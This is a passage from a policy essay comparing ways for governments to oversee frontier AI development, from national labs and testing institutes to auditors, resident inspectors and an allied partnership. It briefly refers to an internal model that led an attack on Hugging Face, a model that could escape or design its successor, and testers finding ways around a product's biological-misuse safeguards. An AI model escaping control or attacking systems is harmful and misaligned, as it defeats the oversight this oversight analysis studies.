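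Britain's AI Security Institute is a partial counterexample. Its advertised research salaries have reached only about £145,000, yet its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute can offer researchers the chance to test several companies' models before the public sees them, which no company can. A government developer would find recruiting harder because it would be asking people to do their current jobs for less money and under stricter rules.

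In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield describes what those rules could involve. Many government facilities hire only citizens, ask about their finances and drug use, and require them to get permission for foreign trips. Staff may work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones or the usual office software. Belfield expects these conditions to hurt recruitment and slow research.

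### The cost of computing

The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent about half a billion dollars training Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Epoch had earlier found that the cost of the largest training runs was growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that trend has continued, a comparable run would cost about $1.7 billion at the end of 2026. Belfield writes that the computing cluster typically costs about ten times as much as a training run, so the cluster for that run would cost roughly $17 billion. Developers also need computing power for experiments, failed runs and serving customers, which helps explain why Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing.

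A determined government could afford to do the work itself. In 2025 Epoch considered a national project that spent the same share of the economy as the Apollo program did at its peak, about $244 billion a year. It estimated that by the end of 2027 such a project could do a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity and computing power equal to about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips. Belfield thought a run of this size might be possible by 2030 without a national project, so the extra money would bring it forward by two or three years.

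No federal program comes close to this scale. The estimate also assumes that Congress would keep paying, and Lockwood asks what would happen to the data centers when Congress fails to pass a budget. During one such lapse, he was lucky to work for a contractor that kept paying him. In the 43-day shutdown that began in October 2025, the agency that oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories sent home about 1,400 of its own employees, while the contractors running the laboratories mostly kept working with money left over from earlier budgets.

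If a government shutdown idled a $17 billion computing cluster for 43 days, it would waste about $500 million, assuming the cluster lost its value evenly over four years. The safety problem could be worse, because the law lets unpaid federal staff keep working only on certain tasks, such as protecting life and property. Guarding a dangerous model would probably qualify, but research into its behavior might not. Congress could avoid both problems by providing several years of funding at once.

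### What public bodies have built

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the largest American public AI program. It directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data and to train AI models for research. The program depends heavily on companies. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that Nvidia, Google and OpenAI were among the 24 companies that sent representatives to its first official meeting. One planned Energy Department supercomputer, Solstice, would have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which is impressive for a public laboratory but only about 1 percent of the computing power in Epoch's national project.

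The National AI Research Resource has a different purpose, which is to widen access to computing power. It has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year*. Dividing computing power among hundreds of teams serves that purpose well, but it leaves no team with enough to build a frontier model.

Switzerland has gone further and built a general-purpose language model. Two public universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus in September 2025, along with its weights and details of its training data. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and learned from 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb puts the computing operations needed for training at six times the parameters multiplied by the tokens:

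6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴

Belfield puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times that of Apertus, and OpenAI released GPT-4 two and a half years earlier. Apertus shows that public employees can train a useful model and be unusually open about how they did it. But they were well behind the frontier, and company staff had already discovered what more capable models could do.

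### How Los Alamos works

A contractor-operated laboratory avoids some of these problems. Triad National Security, formed by the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the nonprofit Battelle, has managed Los Alamos for the Energy Department since 2018. The scientists are Triad's employees, so civil service pay scales don't apply. Federal law limits how much of a contractor employee's pay the government will cover ($671,000 in 2025), but allows exceptions for scientists and engineers with scarce skills.

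The government pays the laboratory's approved costs and gives Triad a fee. Each year officials set goals for Triad and score its performance, and the score determines how much of the fee Triad earns. Good work can also help a contractor keep the contract. A much smaller office of federal employees supervises the site.

The contractor bears little of the liability. The government covers most claims by outsiders unless the contractor's senior managers acted in bad faith or committed willful misconduct, and a separate law protects contractors against claims from nuclear accidents. An AI laboratory would need its own arrangement, and few contractors would accept one that left them with unlimited liability for a catastrophe.

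In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. Staff had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. More than 20 workers received small doses of radiation, and the repository closed for almost three years. Los Alamos had been hurrying to meet a June deadline for removing waste. The Energy Department cut that year's fee for Triad's predecessor to about $6 million of a possible $63 million, and later put the contract out for bids. But taxpayers paid for the recovery, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

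Using a contractor therefore brings back some company incentives in a weaker form. A contractor can't sell the model it builds, so it gains nothing from a hasty release. But it has reasons to meet deadlines and to hide failures that would lower its score. If officials rewarded speed, it would hurry, and it would bear only a small part of the harm from an accident. OpenAI or Anthropic would be an even more awkward choice of contractor, because it could use what its staff learned to improve its own products.

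### The June 2026 executive order

Officials could also learn about dangerous models without running their development. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, creates a voluntary way to do this. Agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. They can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers can also work with officials to choose those partners.

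An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Just Security. President Trump withdrew it in May because he worried it would slow American companies in their race with China. The final order also states that the section does not create a mandatory license.

The tests cover only hacking, not the full range of existential risks. In Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, staff at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommend also considering models' biological and chemical abilities and their ability to automate AI research. They warn that outside testers have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies gave them.

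It is also unclear who has the skill and money to do the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract hackers. The Treasury shares the lead on the tests, but it is fairly new to AI and has published little about its capacity, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

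Officials may have more power in practice than the order gives them. Besides the restriction of Fable 5, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that OpenAI appeared to have limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system "voluntary" in name only. Critics on both left and right therefore think the government has created an unofficial license.

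The public can't check how officials use this power. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the administration finished the detailed framework in August but didn't publish it. In November, the administration refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner points out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders don't even know which models the framework covers. Early access has the same accountability problem as a classified laboratory if the public can't see the rules.

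### Government testing institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests American and foreign models. It signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and the government has updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The 2024 agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after public release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they didn't require anyone to publish the results.

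CAISI's role is uncertain because the June order doesn't mention the center. A former Obama administration lawyer told Axios' *AI+ Government* that people would ask whether the administration was reducing the center's role or redefining it. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a larger version of CAISI with separate divisions for testing, research and emergencies.

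Britain's AI Security Institute provides a clearer example of what early testing can achieve. In July 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer for a customer, before OpenAI released it. The institute's staff, who are public employees, found seven general ways around the product's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI had missed these weaknesses, and it strengthened the safeguards before the launch.

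But the institute had no power to delay the launch, and OpenAI could have ignored its findings. The tests led to changes in the product's safeguards, which a company can often fix quickly and cheaply. They are weaker evidence of how a company would respond if testers found a problem that took a year to solve. The institute's accident in July 2026 shows that testing a model can be dangerous, whoever does it.

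### Auditors under the White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of protection that companies should have under the Accord: controls that monitor their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved. The monitoring should start during training, well before the 30-day window in the June order, and continue while the models are in use.

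The Accord has no legal force. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. But *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

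These auditors aren't public officials, and the companies they audit pay their fees. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much this can matter. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a common fund, and rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The government could pay for AI audits in a similar way without employing the auditors.

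### Resident inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) goes further and stations its own inspectors at every American nuclear power plant, usually at least two. It began the program in 1978 and extended it after the Three Mile Island accident the next year. Plant owners must give the inspectors offices and let them go almost anywhere employees can. The inspectors can't run the reactor or shut it down themselves, but the NRC can order a shutdown. It also moves inspectors to another site after at most seven years, so they don't grow too close to the staff.

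An inspector at an AI company could follow training runs, read safety alerts and ask why a test was continuing. At OpenAI, such an inspector might have questioned the decision to continue on 27 June 2026. Inspection would also need far fewer experts than a government developer would. Stationing ten inspectors at each of five companies would take 50 people and, at $500,000 each, cost $25 million a year.

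The nuclear industry also shows how inspection can fail. At Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate a hole the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, even though inspectors worked on the site. Cracks in the lids of similar reactors had led NRC staff to draft an order in late 2001 to shut the plant by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. By the time workers found the hole in March, only a steel lining about a centimeter thick was left to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's finances had influenced the delay.

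Inspecting an AI company would be even harder than inspecting a nuclear reactor, because a reactor's design changes slowly and engineers know most of the ways it can fail. AI inspectors might see a warning and fail to understand it, as happened to OpenAI's own staff. Officials would also need the legal power to halt the work, which no American regulator clearly has over AI.

### Belfield's allied partnership

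Belfield proposes a partnership that falls between early access and a national laboratory. The United States, its allies and leading companies would jointly pay for large computing clusters and train frontier models on them. Belfield considers full nationalization very unlikely because buying the companies could cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would face strong legal and political opposition. The partnership would let the companies keep profiting. Belfield ranks it against a private project and a national project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best rank.

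| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to encourage a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are Belfield's judgments, and some qualities may matter more than others. A simple sum of the ranks gives the private and national projects 16 points each and the allied project 10. Belfield thinks a national project would be safer and more secure than a company, but more likely to provoke rivals and easier for leaders to misuse.

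The American government would probably make the main decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or withdraw. Because the partners would need to know about each training run, leaders would find it harder to start one in secret. The partnership would begin with a pilot project and grow if the pilot succeeded. It might eventually absorb the remaining private projects, and chipmakers might sell their most advanced chips only to the partnership. At that point, no private company in these countries could develop a dangerous ability before the partnership did.

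Until then, companies could stay ahead. Company engineers would also do much of the partnership's work, just as Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter for the United States and its allies. And companies now need government money less than Belfield expected in 2024. Belfield thought clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars would strain even the largest companies, but investors have since supplied enormous sums, including more than $81 billion in Anthropic's stock market listing.

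### When officials first see the model

The table compares these arrangements with government-run development. The row on resident inspectors assumes that Congress gives an AI regulator powers like the NRC's.

| Arrangement | When officials first see the model | Can they stop it? | Who employs them? | To whom do they answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Up to 30 days before partners get it, or earlier if the developer asks for a ruling | Not under the order | The NSA and other agencies | Appointees and the president |
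| CAISI | When the company provides access | No | The Commerce Department | The commerce secretary |
| UK AI Security Institute | Often before release, if the company agrees | No | The British government | Ministers and Parliament |
| White House Accord | Officials may never see it, since the auditors are private | No | Audit firms that the company pays | The company's board committee |
| Resident inspectors | During training | Their agency can | The regulator | The regulator's leaders and Congress |
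| Allied partnership | While planning the training run | Yes, mainly the US government | The participating governments | Their own governments |
| Contractor-operated laboratory | During training, alongside or after the contractor's staff | Yes | The agency that owns the laboratory | Appointees and Congress |
| Laboratory staffed by civil servants | While building it | Yes | The same agency | Appointees and Congress |

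The second column matters most for Sitaraman and Pascal's argument. Companies use their best models internally first, often long before release, as Rosen and O'Brien explain. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January, lets its staff use it, and plans to share it with partners on 1 June. If officials get access 30 days before that, they first see the model on 2 May, after company staff have used it for four months. By then, it could have escaped or helped design its successor.

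Officials might never see a model that a company keeps for its own research, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Rosen and O'Brien want the NSA to test such models whatever the company plans to do with them.

A better rule would apply earlier. Belfield suggests that companies notify the government before every frontier training run, and that regulators might later require a risk assessment or approval. Training can take months, and nobody knows in advance exactly what a model will be able to do, so officials would need to check it again as it developed. Another check could come before staff start using the model. OpenAI already holds its own review at that stage, and a law could require every frontier developer to hold one, let inspectors attend, and let their agency block the model's use.
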